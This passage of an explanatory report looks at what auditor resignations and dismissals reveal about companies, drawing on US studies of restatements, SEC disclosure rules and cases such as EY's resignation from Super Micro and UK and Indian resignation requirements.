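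Cho and colleagues may understate the risk after resignations, because their sample includes only companies that received an audit report from their new auditor. It excludes companies that collapsed before the new auditor had finished or that never found one, so some of the worst resignations are probably missing. Any study that uses restatements to measure trouble has the same problem, because a company that goes bankrupt may never correct its old accounts.

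### Resignations with no successor named

Lynch found that share prices fell most when an auditor resigned and the company had not named a new one. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk*, by Stephanie Miller and Qin Tan, examines whether these companies' accounts also looked worse. Of the study's 3,186 auditor changes, 433 were resignations without an immediate successor.

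Miller and Tan used two standard scores. The Beneish score estimates how likely it is that a company has manipulated its accounts, based on eight measures such as whether customers' unpaid bills are growing faster than sales. The Altman score estimates the risk of bankruptcy from figures such as profits, sales and working capital. The table shows sums of the coefficients that Miller and Tan report. Each sum is how much more or less often a score was in its warning range than it was for companies that dismissed one auditor and hired another at the same time, other things being equal.

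| Type of auditor change | Warning of manipulation | Warning of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| No immediate successor, but not a resignation | 6 points more often | 9 points less often |
| Resignation with a successor ready | 9 points less often | 7 points less often |
| Resignation with no immediate successor | 14 points more often | 3 points more often |

Both measures looked worse only when the auditor resigned and no successor was ready. Resignations with a successor ready were associated with fewer warnings on both measures, although those differences could have been due to chance.

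The evidence on manipulation is suggestive but weak. Most of the companies lacked some of the necessary data, so the test used only 664 auditor changes. Chance alone would produce a combined effect this strong about one time in twelve.

The bankruptcy result is statistically more secure but more limited than it seems. The paper concludes that bankruptcy risk was significantly higher when the two signs came together. This is true relative to what each sign would suggest separately, but the difference from an ordinary dismissal was only about three percentage points.

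The scores also indicate only possible fraud. The Beneish score gave a warning for 60% of all the company-years in the study, far more than could plausibly involve manipulation. Sales growth alone can trigger a warning, which is any score above −2.2. Under the formula in the paper, a company scores −2.48 if its measures have not changed since the previous year and its profits match its cash flow. If its sales then grow by a third and its other measures stay the same, its score rises by about 0.3 to −2.18.

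Finally, the scores come from the financial year before the auditor left, so they show which companies auditors were leaving but not what happened to those companies afterwards. They can still be useful to an investor, because a resignation with no successor is a reason to recheck accounts the company has already published.

### Lawsuits and business failure

Studies of lawsuits have a similar limitation. Shu, like Krishnan and Krishnan, linked resignations to a risk of lawsuits that the auditor saw, or could have seen, before it left. Neither study reports how likely shareholders are to sue after a resignation, so we can't compare that likelihood with the 7.9% for restatements.

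A resignation may also help cause a lawsuit. If the news makes the share price fall sharply, shareholders may sue to recover their losses, even if the auditor left for a reason unrelated to the company's accounts. This is an inference, but it is a reason not to treat a later lawsuit as proof that the auditor had found a problem.

An early study by DeFond, Ettredge and Smith (1997), *An Investigation of Auditor Resignations*, compared 62 resignations between 1982 and 1987 with 61 other auditor changes. Resignations were more likely where the auditor and the client had disagreed, and where the client's cash flow had declined. The researchers thought this was somewhat consistent with auditors leaving when they distrusted managers whose companies were also getting weaker. Until 1988 the SEC did not require companies to mention a resignation specifically, so some of the 61 other changes may have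 been resignations too. If so, the true difference between the groups may have been larger than the study measured.

*An Ex Post Examination of Auditor Resignations* (Catanach, Irving and colleagues, 2011) provides the most direct evidence on what happens to companies after their auditors resign. It followed companies that then hired one of the largest audit firms and companies that hired a smaller one. Those that hired smaller firms had weaker long-term finances, survived for a shorter time and more often had bad outcomes.

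Catanach and colleagues compared these companies with each other, not with companies whose auditors had stayed, so their study cannot show that a resignation makes failure more likely. It does show that the identity of the new auditor is informative. Large firms were choosier about taking on a client after a resignation, and considered when the old auditor had left and whether they had the right expertise. Irving and Walker (2012), in *Auditor Resignations and the Importance of Monitoring Client Acceptance Risk*, add that the clients smaller firms accepted were riskier on several measures from the start. These clients' poor results probably reflect that selection more than anything the smaller firms did.

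The new auditor's fee may be another clue. Lei and colleagues found that successors charged more when a company had disagreed with its previous auditor. Successors can question the old auditor and inspect the books before agreeing on a price, so investors might learn something from the fee. But a higher fee may also only reflect more work.

As a predictor of business failure, a resignation often comes late. In Cho and colleagues' sample, 71% of companies had made a loss in the year before they changed auditor, and 40% had already received a going-concern warning. For investors in that 40%, a resignation probably added little to the warning.

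How well a resignation predicts failure may also change over time. Rama and Read found that the Big Four were resigning from healthier clients by 2003, so even an accurate failure rate from the 1980s or 1990s could be a poor guide to resignations today.

### Which comes first, the departure or the trouble?

Ying Huang and Susan Scholz (2012) found in *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* that restatements also lead to resignations, especially when the restatements are severe or announced in a press release. After a resignation, companies with severe restatements were more likely to hire a smaller auditor. This could explain part of what Catanach and colleagues found, since some of the companies that hired small audit firms and later failed may have been in serious trouble before their auditors resigned.

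*Do Financial Restatements Lead to Auditor Changes?* argues that companies also dismiss the auditor that missed the error to win back investors' trust after a restatement. The paper found that auditor changes became more likely after a restatement, especially where the restatement was severe or the company was well governed. Share prices also responded better to the change when the restatement had been worse, so investors seem to have understood that the company was trying to restore trust.

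Auditor changes often follow restatements. Among the changes that Cho and colleagues studied, 17.3% came within a year after a restatement, compared with 7.1% that came before one.

The PCAOB's calculation avoids the most obvious form of this problem because it counts only auditor changes that came before the restatement. But it uses the date the company announced the restatement, and the company may have known about the error for months by then. Suppose an auditor discovers in March that a client has recorded false sales. The auditor resigns in April, and the company announces a restatement in June. In the data, the resignation appears to predict the restatement, although the auditor's discovery led to both.

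In the study by Cho and colleagues, companies that had restated shortly before changing auditor had 38% higher odds of later restating accounts the old auditor had audited. The first restatement may have led the auditor to leave and also been a sign that there was more to correct.

### A new auditor finds old mistakes

The PCAOB's figures may also reflect new auditors finding errors that the old ones missed, whatever the reason for the change. *Changing Auditors?* (Dunshee, 2025) quotes Dan Goelzer, a former PCAOB board member, who was not surprised by the PCAOB's findings for this reason. A new firm makes no assumptions based on earlier audits, has no reason to defend past mistakes, and may do extra work while it gets to know the client.

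Every new auditor has to check the year's opening figures, which are the previous year's closing figures. If the old auditor approved $10 million of stock on December 31 and the new one can find evidence for only $8 million on January 1, last year's accounts were probably wrong. Sometimes a new auditor also re-audits the whole previous year. Cho and colleagues found that this happened in 748 of their 5,299 cases, or 14%. The company later restated the accounts the old auditor had approved in 13.8% of those cases, compared with 6.0% of the others.

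New auditors may also have a commercial motive to look for errors in the previous auditor's work. They were more likely to repeat the old audit when the two firms had often exchanged clients, so that the new auditor could expect to win more business if the old one's reputation suffered. If so, the chance of a restatement depends partly on whether the two firms are close rivals, which has no bearing on whether the client is honest.

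These second audits account for only about 27% of the later restatements in the sample, so they cannot explain most of the pattern. New auditors also chose to repeat the work when they doubted it, so those accounts may have been worse to begin with.

Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, better isolated the effect of a new auditor by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find another firm whether or not anything was wrong with their accounts. Singer and Zhang matched former Andersen clients whose errors had begun in 2000 or 2001 with companies whose errors began at the same time but which kept their auditor throughout. The former Andersen clients' errors were discovered significantly sooner.

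This is good evidence that a change of auditor can itself cause an earlier restatement, though the size of the effect may not be typical, because firms that took over Andersen clients after Enron had good reason to be unusually careful. The study included only companies that eventually restated, so it shows that new auditors find errors sooner, but not that they find errors that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Part of the jump in restatements after an auditor change may therefore be corrections that would have come a year or two later anyway.

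### What an investor can conclude

An auditor's departure can predict trouble without causing it. The cause may hardly matter to an investor deciding whether to keep a share. If restatements are three times as common after an auditor change, the investor should take that into account whether the old auditor left to avoid a risky client, the new one was more careful, or the company was struggling and so more likely to have both an auditor change and a restatement.

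It matters more whether the departure adds anything to what investors already know. A company with heavy losses, a going-concern warning and a recent restatement is risky even if its auditor stays. The PCAOB's figures do not adjust for these factors, but Cho and colleagues did, and found that a resignation was not clearly worse than another kind of auditor change. Other details in the filing may be more useful than whether the auditor resigned. For instance, Burks and Stevens found that dismissals late in the financial year raised the chance of a restatement by roughly 40%.

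A company's response to a resignation can also change the outcome. Menon and Williams (2008), in *Management turnover following auditor resignations*, argue that a board has good reason to replace the chief executive and the chief financial officer after an auditor resigns, both to improve the accounts and to restore confidence in them. If the new managers rescue the company, the resignation will look like a false alarm in the data, even though it prompted the change in management that saved the company. New managers may also be more willing to correct the accounts, since the mistakes were not theirs, so a restatement after a resignation could be a sign of recovery.

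An auditor's departure can also harm the company directly. The company has to find a new auditor, and the search may make its accounts late. If the new auditor repeats the previous year's audit, the wait is about 15% longer, according to Cho and colleagues, or roughly two weeks for a typical company. Lenders may lose patience, and a stock exchange can eventually remove a company that does not publish its accounts. The departure might therefore cause a weak company to fail when it would otherwise have survived.

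These differences matter to regulators. Australia used to require auditors to get consent before resigning. If a rule like that kept a worried auditor in place, it might spare the company a disruptive search for a new one. But it would not correct errors in the accounts, and it could delay the arrival of a new auditor who would have found them.

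## Why do so few US filings admit a disagreement?

More than 1,400 companies changed auditor in 2004, but *1 in 4 Companies Switch* (2005) reports that only 19 US companies said they had done so because of a disagreement over accounting. Companies that dismiss their auditor late in the year, when a serious dispute is most likely, admit no more disputes than other companies do, which suggests that some disagreements go unreported. The rules let a company leave out most of what investors would want to know, and the former auditor seldom has much reason to disclose it.

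### How little the filings say

Glass Lewis, a firm that advises institutional investors, also counted how many companies gave no reason for changing auditor. The Council of Institutional Investors (2008), which represents pension funds, quoted these figures when it asked the SEC to make companies explain every change.

| Year | Companies that changed auditor | Share that gave no reason |
|---|---|---|
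| 2004 | 1,451 | 59% |
| 2005 | 1,430 | 72% |
| 2006 | 1,322 | About 75% |

For 2006, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Tell the Public Why the Auditor Split* (2007) puts the unexplained changes at more than 1,000, or at least 76%, while the Advisory Committee on the Auditing Profession, which advised the US Treasury, puts them at about 70%. Part of the rise after 2004 may be coincidental. Many audit firms were giving up public clients around then because of new regulation, and a company has no reason to hide that explanation.

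Companies that blamed a disagreement made up about 3% of the total in 2003 and just over 1% in 2004. Reportable events were more common, occurring in about 9% of the auditor changes that Whisenant and colleagues studied from the mid-1990s. These counts are old, but companies still have no general duty to give a reason for changing auditors.

*Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* quotes Calderon, Ofobike and Cheh (2011), who concluded that companies use boilerplate and "adopt a check-the-box approach to compliance" with Item 304. Lawyers' advice helps explain why the filings look so alike. Cooley tells companies to use the rule's own terms, such as "dismissed", and to avoid phrases like "parted ways". It also says they can usually reuse the same text in the next two proxy statements. This advice is sensible, since "parted ways" would tell investors even less,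 but a company that follows it can meet every requirement using only standard wording.

### Do the disclosures predict restatements?

In *Opaque Auditor Dismissal Disclosures* (2021), Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens tested whether the filings are useful. They studied about 1,400 dismissals and excluded resignations, which they considered a clear enough warning already. They compared the concerns a company disclosed with when in its financial year it dismissed the auditor, as predictors of a later restatement.

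Companies that reported a disagreement or another concern of the auditor's were not systematically more likely to restate than companies that reported nothing, according to the Mendoza College of Business, where Burks teaches. But a dismissal in the third or fourth quarter, or during the auditor's work after the year-end, raised the chance of a restatement by roughly 40%.

In their abstract, which Marsh reproduces in *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*, Burks and Stevens report that material weaknesses and delistings also became more likely the later in the year a company dismissed its auditor. The pattern remained after they controlled for what the companies had disclosed. The disclosures themselves did not help predict restatements or delistings. Burks and Stevens do not make that claim about material weaknesses in the abstract, perhaps because a warning about weak controls is itself a reportable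 event.

The study changed a good deal before publication. Press coverage in *Investors* (Roddel 2017) and the magazine *CFO* describes an earlier draft from 2017.

| | 2017 draft | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals studied | 3,976 | About 1,400 |
| Restatement after a late dismissal | Odds roughly double | Chance rises by roughly 40% |
| Material weakness after a late dismissal | Odds more than quadruple | More likely |
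| Value of the disclosures | Little, once timing is known | None for restatements and delistings |

The restatement figure changed in size as well as in units. If 10% of companies restate after an early dismissal, doubling the odds would raise the rate to about 18% for late dismissals, while the published 40% increase would raise it to only 14%. At that rate, 86 out of 100 late dismissals would still not lead to a restatement.

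The finding that disclosures are useless calls for some caution, because so few companies disclose anything. If 140 of the 1,400 companies reported a concern and 10% of companies normally restate, chance alone could move the restatement rate among those 140 by about five percentage points either way. The study could therefore have missed an effect as large as the one it found for timing. A missed effect is less likely given the draft, which covered nearly three times as many dismissals and also found that the disclosures had little predictive value.

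An honest disclosure of a disagreement might also fail to predict a restatement because the auditor won the argument and the company corrected its figures before publishing them. But this cannot explain why companies that dismissed their auditor late reported no more disputes than companies that did so early.

Kim and colleagues found that companies that changed auditor during the year-end audit were riskier, and more likely to restate or receive a going-concern warning in their first year with the new auditor. Yet companies in riskier groups disclosed fewer problems in their filings. Those that changed auditor during the year-end audit disclosed the fewest, followed by those that changed in the fourth quarter and then those that changed earlier.

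### A narrow definition that is hard to enforce

Few filings admit a disagreement partly because Item 304 defines the term narrowly. An auditor and a client can be in bitter conflict over fees, deadlines or staffing without having a disagreement in this sense.

When the software company Computer Associates dismissed Ernst & Young in 1999, it told investors that there had been no disagreement over accounting and no reportable event. A few years later, while the SEC and the Justice Department were pursuing company officials, an allegation surfaced that Computer Associates had fired the firm in retaliation for making it disclose details of its top executives' pay.

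The journalist Floyd Norris, quoted by the Council of Institutional Investors, thought the filing might have complied with the rules even so, because Computer Associates had made the disclosure its auditor wanted and no dispute remained. That defence looks weak on its own, because Item 304 also covers resolved disagreements. A better one might be that the argument concerned what the company said about pay in its proxy statement, not the financial statements, and so fell outside the definition of a disagreement.

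The case shows that to punish a company for an incomplete filing, the SEC would have to prove that the dispute met every part of the definition of a disagreement. Evidence of retaliation would not be enough, since Item 304 doesn't require a company to disclose its motive. Much of the evidence the SEC would need may consist of conversations that the participants don't want to repeat.

Under these rules, a company that changes auditor need not give a reason, even when there has been a disagreement or a reportable event. Suffolk Bancorp, for example, disclosed its dispute with the audit firm Grant Thornton but denied that this was why it had dismissed the firm, and investors had no way to check the denial. Even people who follow the rules closely can overestimate what they require. Fusco, of Grant Thornton, told CFO that a company must give a reason if there has been a disagreement or a reportable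 event, but not otherwise.

### Resignations that become dismissals

A company that expects its auditor to resign can dismiss it first and truthfully report a dismissal. Scholz described some dismissals as "implicit resignations" for this reason.

A company that dismisses its auditor before the auditor resigns may keep more than the resignation out of the filing. Several reportable events depend on what the auditor has told the company, for instance that it needs to expand the audit because of something it has found. If the company dismisses the auditor before receiving such a warning, it may have no event to report. This is an inference from the rule's wording, and an auditor that expected to be dismissed could prevent the omission by giving its warning at once.

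Nobody knows how common such dismissals are. Companies called about 40% of auditor changes resignations in 2005, according to *Parsing the Reasons for Auditor Resignations* (2006), compared with 17% in the first half of 2026. Some of that gap must reflect the heavy workload that led auditors to drop clients in 2005, and the two counts may not cover the same companies.

In their 2017 draft, Burks and Stevens found that companies that dismissed their auditor after the second quarter were almost as likely to restate their financial statements as companies whose auditor had resigned. This hints that some late dismissals may be disguised resignations, but the result could also arise if companies fired auditors for asking awkward questions.

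### Why the former auditor does not correct the record

The auditor's Exhibit 16 letter only has to address what the company has written, so if the company gives no reason for changing auditors, the letter doesn't have to discuss one. An auditor that believes its client fired it for being too strict can still truthfully agree with every sentence in the filing.

The company and the auditor also have good reason to agree on the wording beforehand, because neither wants the auditor to contradict the company publicly. They can most easily agree on the language of Item 304 itself, with "no" in front of "disagreements". This too is an inference, since such negotiations leave no public record, but it would explain why filings still use boilerplate even though the procedure lets the auditor respond last.

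An auditor that says more takes a risk, because it owes the client confidentiality and the client might sue over what it says in the public letter. Auditors also want a reputation for discretion, so they tend to keep quiet even about a client that has fired them, according to CFO's account of the draft. A finance director choosing a new auditor might well avoid a firm that had embarrassed its last client.

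In 2008, as a partial remedy, the Advisory Committee on the Auditing Profession proposed requiring companies to state in plain English why an auditor had left, every time one did, and whether the audit committee agreed with the explanation. The auditor would then comment on the explanation's accuracy. Two large audit firms objected. Ernst & Young expected more boilerplate and suggested that a longer list of objective events to report could be more useful. BDO Seidman pointed out that an auditor has no basis for confirming why management dismissed it.

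BDO's objection makes sense for dismissals, since only management knows its own motives, but it doesn't apply to resignations, where the auditor knows why it left. Ernst & Young had an interest in avoiding awkward public letters, but the nearly empty statements British auditors used to publish suggest its worry was reasonable. The SEC has not adopted the proposal.

### Perhaps most changes really are routine

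Companies could reply that they disclose little in their filings because they have little to disclose. Many auditor changes do have ordinary causes. When GAO surveyed companies that had changed auditor, the reasons it listed included lower fees, better service and more knowledge of the industry. GAO found that only about 4% of large companies said their auditor had resigned or declined to stand for re-election.

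About 40% of the companies surveyed, and two-thirds of the large ones, told GAO they had wanted a better working relationship with their auditor. This answer is harder to interpret, because it could mean they wanted an auditor who returned calls promptly or one who asked fewer questions. A company that wanted fewer questions might sincerely say it wanted a more responsive auditor.

The reply is probably right about most filings, but investors need to be able to tell from the filings which auditor changes are routine. In the earlier illustration, 1,100 companies changed auditor and 87 of them announced a serious restatement within a year. At the 2004 rate, only about 13 of the 1,100 would give an accounting disagreement as the reason. Even if all 13 restated, the other 74 restatements would come from companies that had given no such warning. Many of those 74 filings could still be truthful,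 because the company and its old auditor may not have known about the error at the time.

The evidence on timing counts more heavily against the idea that companies kept quiet only when they had nothing to report. If that were true, the groups with more trouble ahead should have disclosed more problems, but neither Burks and Stevens nor Kim and colleagues found that they did. The later trouble could also have arisen without a dispute, because a new auditor who arrives in November may make mistakes in the rush. Burks and Stevens considered this explanation and concluded that undisclosed conflict with the old auditor fitted the data better, though they could not observe such conflicts directly.

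Companies sometimes explain more when the SEC asks them directly than they do on the form. In 2010 the SEC asked Blue Wave Group why it had fired its auditor. The company replied that the auditor had misled it about the firm's expertise, and that its main contact there was "an associate still in school". It had kept the auditor longer than it wanted to because its annual report was due. These complaints were about service, so none would have counted as a disagreement, and a filing could have left them out and still been accurate.

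Burks suggests that the SEC should regularly ask such questions when it reviews companies' filings. It later publishes these reviews along with the companies' replies. This would be cheap, and companies might give a more candid first account if they expected a follow-up question. But investors would still be reading only the company's side, and a company that had fired its auditor for being too strict could also say that the service was poor.

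### What a date can reveal

A company whose financial year is the calendar year normally files its annual report in early spring and decides soon afterwards whether to keep its auditor. It has to decide early because the auditor must review the first-quarter accounts and shareholders usually vote on the appointment. Audit Analytics' *When do Companies Change Auditor?* found that 31% of auditor changes at 3,000 large and medium-sized US companies between 2012 and 2016 fell in March and April, nearly twice the share an even spread would give.

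If such a company dismisses its auditor in September, it has probably changed its mind about a firm it chose in the spring, when it already knew the fee, so something likely happened in between. The company can write that there was no disagreement, but it cannot easily backdate the dismissal to April. It must file within four business days, and its former auditor will read the filing and can contradict a false date without revealing anything confidential.

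A company that dismisses its auditor over a dispute often can't choose a less suspicious date without defeating its purpose. If the dispute begins in August, it is too late to dismiss the auditor in April of that year, and by the following April the auditor will have finished the audit that the company wanted to stop. But a sentence denying any disagreement takes no effort to write, so companies can include it whether or not they have a problem.

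The dates of auditor changes can by themselves suggest a disagreement, as records of one SEC proceeding show. Winner's Circle dismissed Ernst & Young one day after the firm questioned whether the company could stay in business. The next auditor, Weinberg, gave a clean opinion in May 1993 but raised similar doubts on October 25. The company's successor dismissed Weinberg 23 days later and then hired a third auditor, who lasted 22 days.

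Most departure dates are much less informative. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* linked abrupt departures to riskier clients, but it counted a departure as planned only if it came between the audit report and the shareholders' meeting. Its "abrupt" group must therefore include many harmless changes, such as those that follow a merger between audit firms.

The date of a dismissal may become more informative as companies learn how investors read it. Burks advised finance directors with legitimate reasons to change auditors to do so before the end of the second quarter, so that investors would not group them with "the bad apples". Honest companies can easily move their dismissals, but a company in the middle of a dispute usually cannot wait. If 100 companies dismiss their auditor late in the year and ten later restate, the restatement rate is 10%. If half of the other 90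 act earlier next time, 55 late dismissals remain and the rate rises to 18%.

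## What happens when a departing auditor states its reasons?

When an auditor explains why it is leaving, investors learn where to look for problems, but they seldom learn enough to tell whether the auditor is right. The company usually disputes the explanation, and most of the evidence stays confidential. The best-known recent case is American, although US rules don't require anyone to give a reason. The UK and India do require one, but three cases from 2026 suggest that the stated reasons can still be hard to interpret.

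### EY's resignation from Super Micro

Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, hired EY to audit its accounts for the first time for the year to June 30, 2024. Super Micro had paid the SEC a $17.5 million penalty in 2020 over revenue it had recorded too early.

In late July 2024, EY told Super Micro's audit committee that it was worried about the company's governance, its transparency and whether EY was getting complete information. It also warned that the annual report might be late, according to Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* (2024). The board set up a special committee to investigate. In August, Hindenburg Research, a short seller that profits when a company's shares fall, accused Super Micro of manipulating its accounts, and the company said its annual report would be late. In September, the press reported that the Justice Department was investigating.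 EY had raised its concerns before Hindenburg made its accusation, as NBC New York's *Super Micro shares plunge 33% as auditor resigns after raising concerns* (2024) points out, so it could not have been reacting to Hindenburg.

The special committee gave EY its interim findings on October 2. Later that month EY resigned in the middle of the audit, writing that it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it and that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". EY also doubted that the board could oversee the company independently of its chief executive, Charles Liang.

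Parts of that letter match the reportable events in Item 304 almost word for word, so Super Micro had to disclose them. Item 304 lists only distrust of management, but EY also distrusted the audit committee. That committee is supposed to protect the auditor from management, so an auditor that trusts neither has almost nobody at the company to take concerns to.

Super Micro announced the resignation on Wednesday, October 30. EY had sent its letter the week before, so if the company met its four-day deadline, EY must have resigned that Thursday or Friday. Investors then traded for at least two days without knowing about the resignation. After the announcement, the shares fell 33% in a day to $33.07, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. By Friday they were down 45% for the week. The company said it disagreed with EY's decision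 and did not expect to restate any earlier quarterly results.

The resignation almost certainly caused most of this drop, because investors already knew about Hindenburg's accusations, the late annual report and the federal investigation. The announcement also combined several of the signs that researchers have found most worrying: a large firm had resigned partway through an audit, with no successor ready, after giving some of the gravest warnings on the SEC's list.

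Super Micro's lenders gave the company more time to produce audited accounts but required it to keep at least $150 million in unrestricted cash. In November the company hired BDO, another large audit firm.

### Was EY right?

The special committee announced its conclusions on December 2, 2024. It found no misconduct by management or the board and said the audit committee had acted independently. It also said that the facts it had examined, including the interim findings it had given EY on October 2, did not support EY's resignation or the conclusions in EY's letter, according to TipRanks. The review had covered more than nine million documents and 68 interviews, Tech Monitor reported, and the shares rose 29% that day.

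The investigation was large but not fully independent. The committee consisted of a single director, Susie Giordano, who had joined the board in August 2024 to lead it, according to Fortune (2024). Giordano had no earlier decisions at the company to defend, but the board had chosen her, and part of EY's complaint was that the board could not stand up to the chief executive. The committee also recommended that Super Micro appoint a new chief financial officer and a chief compliance officer, which suggests that something was wrong.

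NBC New York reported that JPMorgan analysts therefore wanted to know whether BDO would accept the committee's findings or carry out its own review. Super Micro published its overdue accounts on February 25, 2025. BDO gave a clean opinion on the figures, and the company did not restate earlier years, but BDO gave an adverse opinion on its internal controls. Super Micro reported material weaknesses in those controls again in its next annual report, in August 2025.

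BDO's work supports one of EY's concerns, the one about controls. BDO did not find the accounts materially wrong, but EY had never said they were. EY had said it did not trust the people supplying the information, and accounts can be right even if the auditor has good reason to distrust the company's managers. BDO may also have done extra checks because it had read EY's letter. Still, BDO's clean opinion on the accounts makes it much less likely that EY had found a large fraud.

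The question of trust is still open, mainly because EY never published its evidence and referred only to "information that has recently come to our attention". Outsiders cannot tell whether BDO and the special committee judged the same information differently or never saw it. An auditor can also be right to resign from a company whose accounts turn out to be fine, since even a small chance of a large loss can outweigh the fee. EY had another reason to be cautious, because it had not yet signed an opinion on Super Micro and so had no past audits to answer for.

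Super Micro's other legal trouble does not show whether EY was right about the company's financial reporting either. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people connected with the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China, but even convictions would concern export controls, not accounting. The SEC's 2020 penalty did concern accounting, but for years long before EY became its auditor.

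According to Fortune (2025), Super Micro blamed EY for its late reports and said the investigation cost $18.6 million. Shareholders paid for EY's mistake if EY was wrong, but they may have got better controls for the money if it was right.

### The UK requires a reason

In the UK, section 519 of the Companies Act 2006 requires the departing auditor to write the explanation. If the client is a listed company, a bank or an insurer, the auditor must always state its reasons for leaving. It must separately say whether shareholders or creditors ought to know anything about its departure. An auditor that resigns must send this statement with its notice of resignation. If the auditor reports anything that shareholders or creditors should know, the company has 14 days to send them the statement or ask a court to block it.

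MHA's resignation from British & American Investment Trust in June 2026 shows how the two parts can conflict. The trust owns rights to some feature films, which are hard to value because few people buy and sell them. The trust's management relied on a valuation by a film industry expert, and MHA had its own expert check it.

MHA concluded that management's figure was not materially wrong and gave the accounts a clean opinion in April. But management had said that the extra checks were unnecessary, and MHA said it was resigning because management kept saying so. MHA then stated that there were no "reasons or matters" connected with its departure that shareholders or creditors needed to know about. British & American Investment Trust published both statements in *Resignation of Auditor* (2026).

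The board said it was surprised and repeated MHA's assurance that there was nothing shareholders needed to know. It stressed that MHA had accepted the value of the film rights without change, and complained that MHA had not identified its expert or explained how the expert had valued the rights. This defends the valuation, but MHA had objected to how management responded when an auditor checked its work, not to the valuation itself. Management's behaviour could matter again next year with a different asset.

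Shareholders still learned from a few sentences which asset the dispute concerned, that the disputed checks had gone ahead, and that the auditor was satisfied with the result. If MHA had resigned without giving a reason, just over five weeks after the trust published its results, shareholders might have suspected something much worse.

Item 304 would probably have required the trust to report the dispute as a disagreement, but not to say that MHA left because of it.

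Quantum Data Energy, another company listed in London, is a less satisfying example. Its auditor, Crowe, resigned on April 28, 2026, two business days before the company's annual report was due. The company missed the deadline, and its shares were still suspended in mid-June.

Quantum Data Energy called Crowe's reasons "vague and expressed in hedged terms" and rejected them in its *Company’s Response to Former Auditor Resignation* (2026). It said Crowe had given no warning, and that the partner in charge had written as late as April 23 about scheduling a meeting to complete the audit. The company had asked Crowe for details without success and was considering legal action.

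The company rejected Crowe's reasons in its announcement without repeating them, so a shareholder who read only the announcement could not judge whether they were vague. The company also pointed out that Crowe faced fines and court cases, but these have little bearing on whether Crowe's concerns about Quantum were justified.

According to the announcement, Crowe stayed on as auditor of the company's subsidiaries, which would be surprising if it had lost all trust in the people running the group. The successor auditor and the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, both considered Crowe's reasons and the company's answers before clearing the new appointment. That suggests neither saw a reason for every firm to refuse the audit. It does not mean they thought Crowe was wrong, and the only account of the clearance here comes from the company.

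The threat of legal action may help explain the hedged wording. An auditor that must give a reason, and expects its former client to dispute it, has an incentive to write as little as the law permits. This is an inference, since Crowe has not explained its choice of words.

### India makes the auditor finish first

India's securities regulator, SEBI, tightened its rules in October 2019 after a run of abrupt auditor resignations. According to Vinod Kothari's *SEBI tightens its norm on resignation of auditors* (2019), many auditors had been leaving before their terms ended because companies did not cooperate or give them the information they needed. Some auditors said only that they were too busy. SEBI worried in *Resignation of statutory auditors from listed entities and their material subsidiaries* (2019) that such departures left investors without reliable figures.

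Under SEBI's circular, an auditor has to complete certain work before it can resign:

- If it resigns within 45 days after the end of a quarter, it must first issue its report on that quarter.
- If it resigns later than that, it must also issue its report on the following quarter.
- If it has already signed its reports on the first three quarters of the financial year, it must finish the fourth quarter and the annual audit.

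Suppose a quarter ends on June 30. An auditor that wants to leave on August 1 only has to report on April to June. One that wants to leave on September 1 must also report on July to September, so it has to stay until the company has prepared those figures, some time after September 30.

An auditor that distrusts its client may therefore have to keep working with it for months. To address this, SEBI requires the company to keep supplying documents until the auditor has finished. If the company does not, the auditor must say so in a disclaimer in its report. The SEC would not accept such a disclaimer from a US company.

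SEBI also specifies what a resigning auditor must explain. An auditor with concerns about management must take them directly to the chair of the audit committee. When it resigns, it must complete a form giving detailed reasons and describing what it did about its concerns beforehand. If the company withheld information, the auditor must state whether management was responsible, whether the missing information could significantly affect the accounts, and whether the same information was missing for earlier accounts. If it was, the auditor must explain why it approved those accounts. It must also declare that there is "no other material reason" for its resignation.

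That declaration makes a polite excuse riskier. A US auditor can truthfully agree with a company's bland filing without mentioning why it left, but an Indian auditor that claims to be too busy when it has lost trust in management has signed a false statement.

The company must publish the auditor's reasons within 24 hours of receiving them. The audit committee must discuss the auditor's concerns, and the company must publish the committee's views within 24 hours of the meeting.

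The Companies Act 2013 separately requires the auditor to file its reasons with the company and the Registrar of Companies within 30 days. *Removal and Resignation of Auditor (Sec 140) Part-2*, a note from ICSI, the institute of company secretaries, says the auditor must use Form ADT-3. The basic penalty for not filing is 50,000 rupees (a few hundred US dollars) or the auditor's fee, whichever is lower, according to the text of the Act reproduced by ICAI, the accountants' institute. *CA penalised for Not Complying with Auditor Resignation Rules* (Nidhi, 2025) describes the authorities enforcing the rule against an accountant.

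### SpiceJet's missing evidence

Kalyaniwalla & Mistry, the auditor of the Indian budget airline SpiceJet, resigned in December 2026, saying it could not get enough evidence on several important matters. These included whether the airline could stay in business, whether it would recover money it had long been owed, and whether its suppliers agreed with the balances in its books. The auditor had raised many of these points in a letter on September 30, and the airline had not resolved them, according to IANS's *SpiceJet auditor resigns, cites inability to obtain sufficient audit evidence* (2026).

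SpiceJet's board accepted the resignation on Saturday, December 5, effective once the audit for the year to March 31, 2026 was complete. The airline published its results on Sunday, more than eight months after that year ended. Free Press Journal's *SpiceJet’s Financial Turbulence Intensifies, Auditor Resigns Amid ₹1,805 Crore Annual Loss* (2026) reports that the auditor, Kalyaniwalla & Mistry, gave a disclaimer of opinion. The firm had tried to get the evidence in other ways where it could. Investors therefore got an audit report before the auditor left, but in it the auditor said it could not vouch for the accounts.

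Kalyaniwalla & Mistry also said it could not tell whether management had restricted its access to evidence or whether the causes were beyond management's control. SEBI's form requires auditors to address this point because a restriction by management would be much more alarming. The auditor did address it, but investors still do not know which explanation is correct.

The auditor also said that continuing would have taken so much more time and money that it considered the work commercially unsustainable. Scholz observed that, for American companies, such a motive is hard to separate from worry about the client. The same is true here, even though the auditor gave both reasons.

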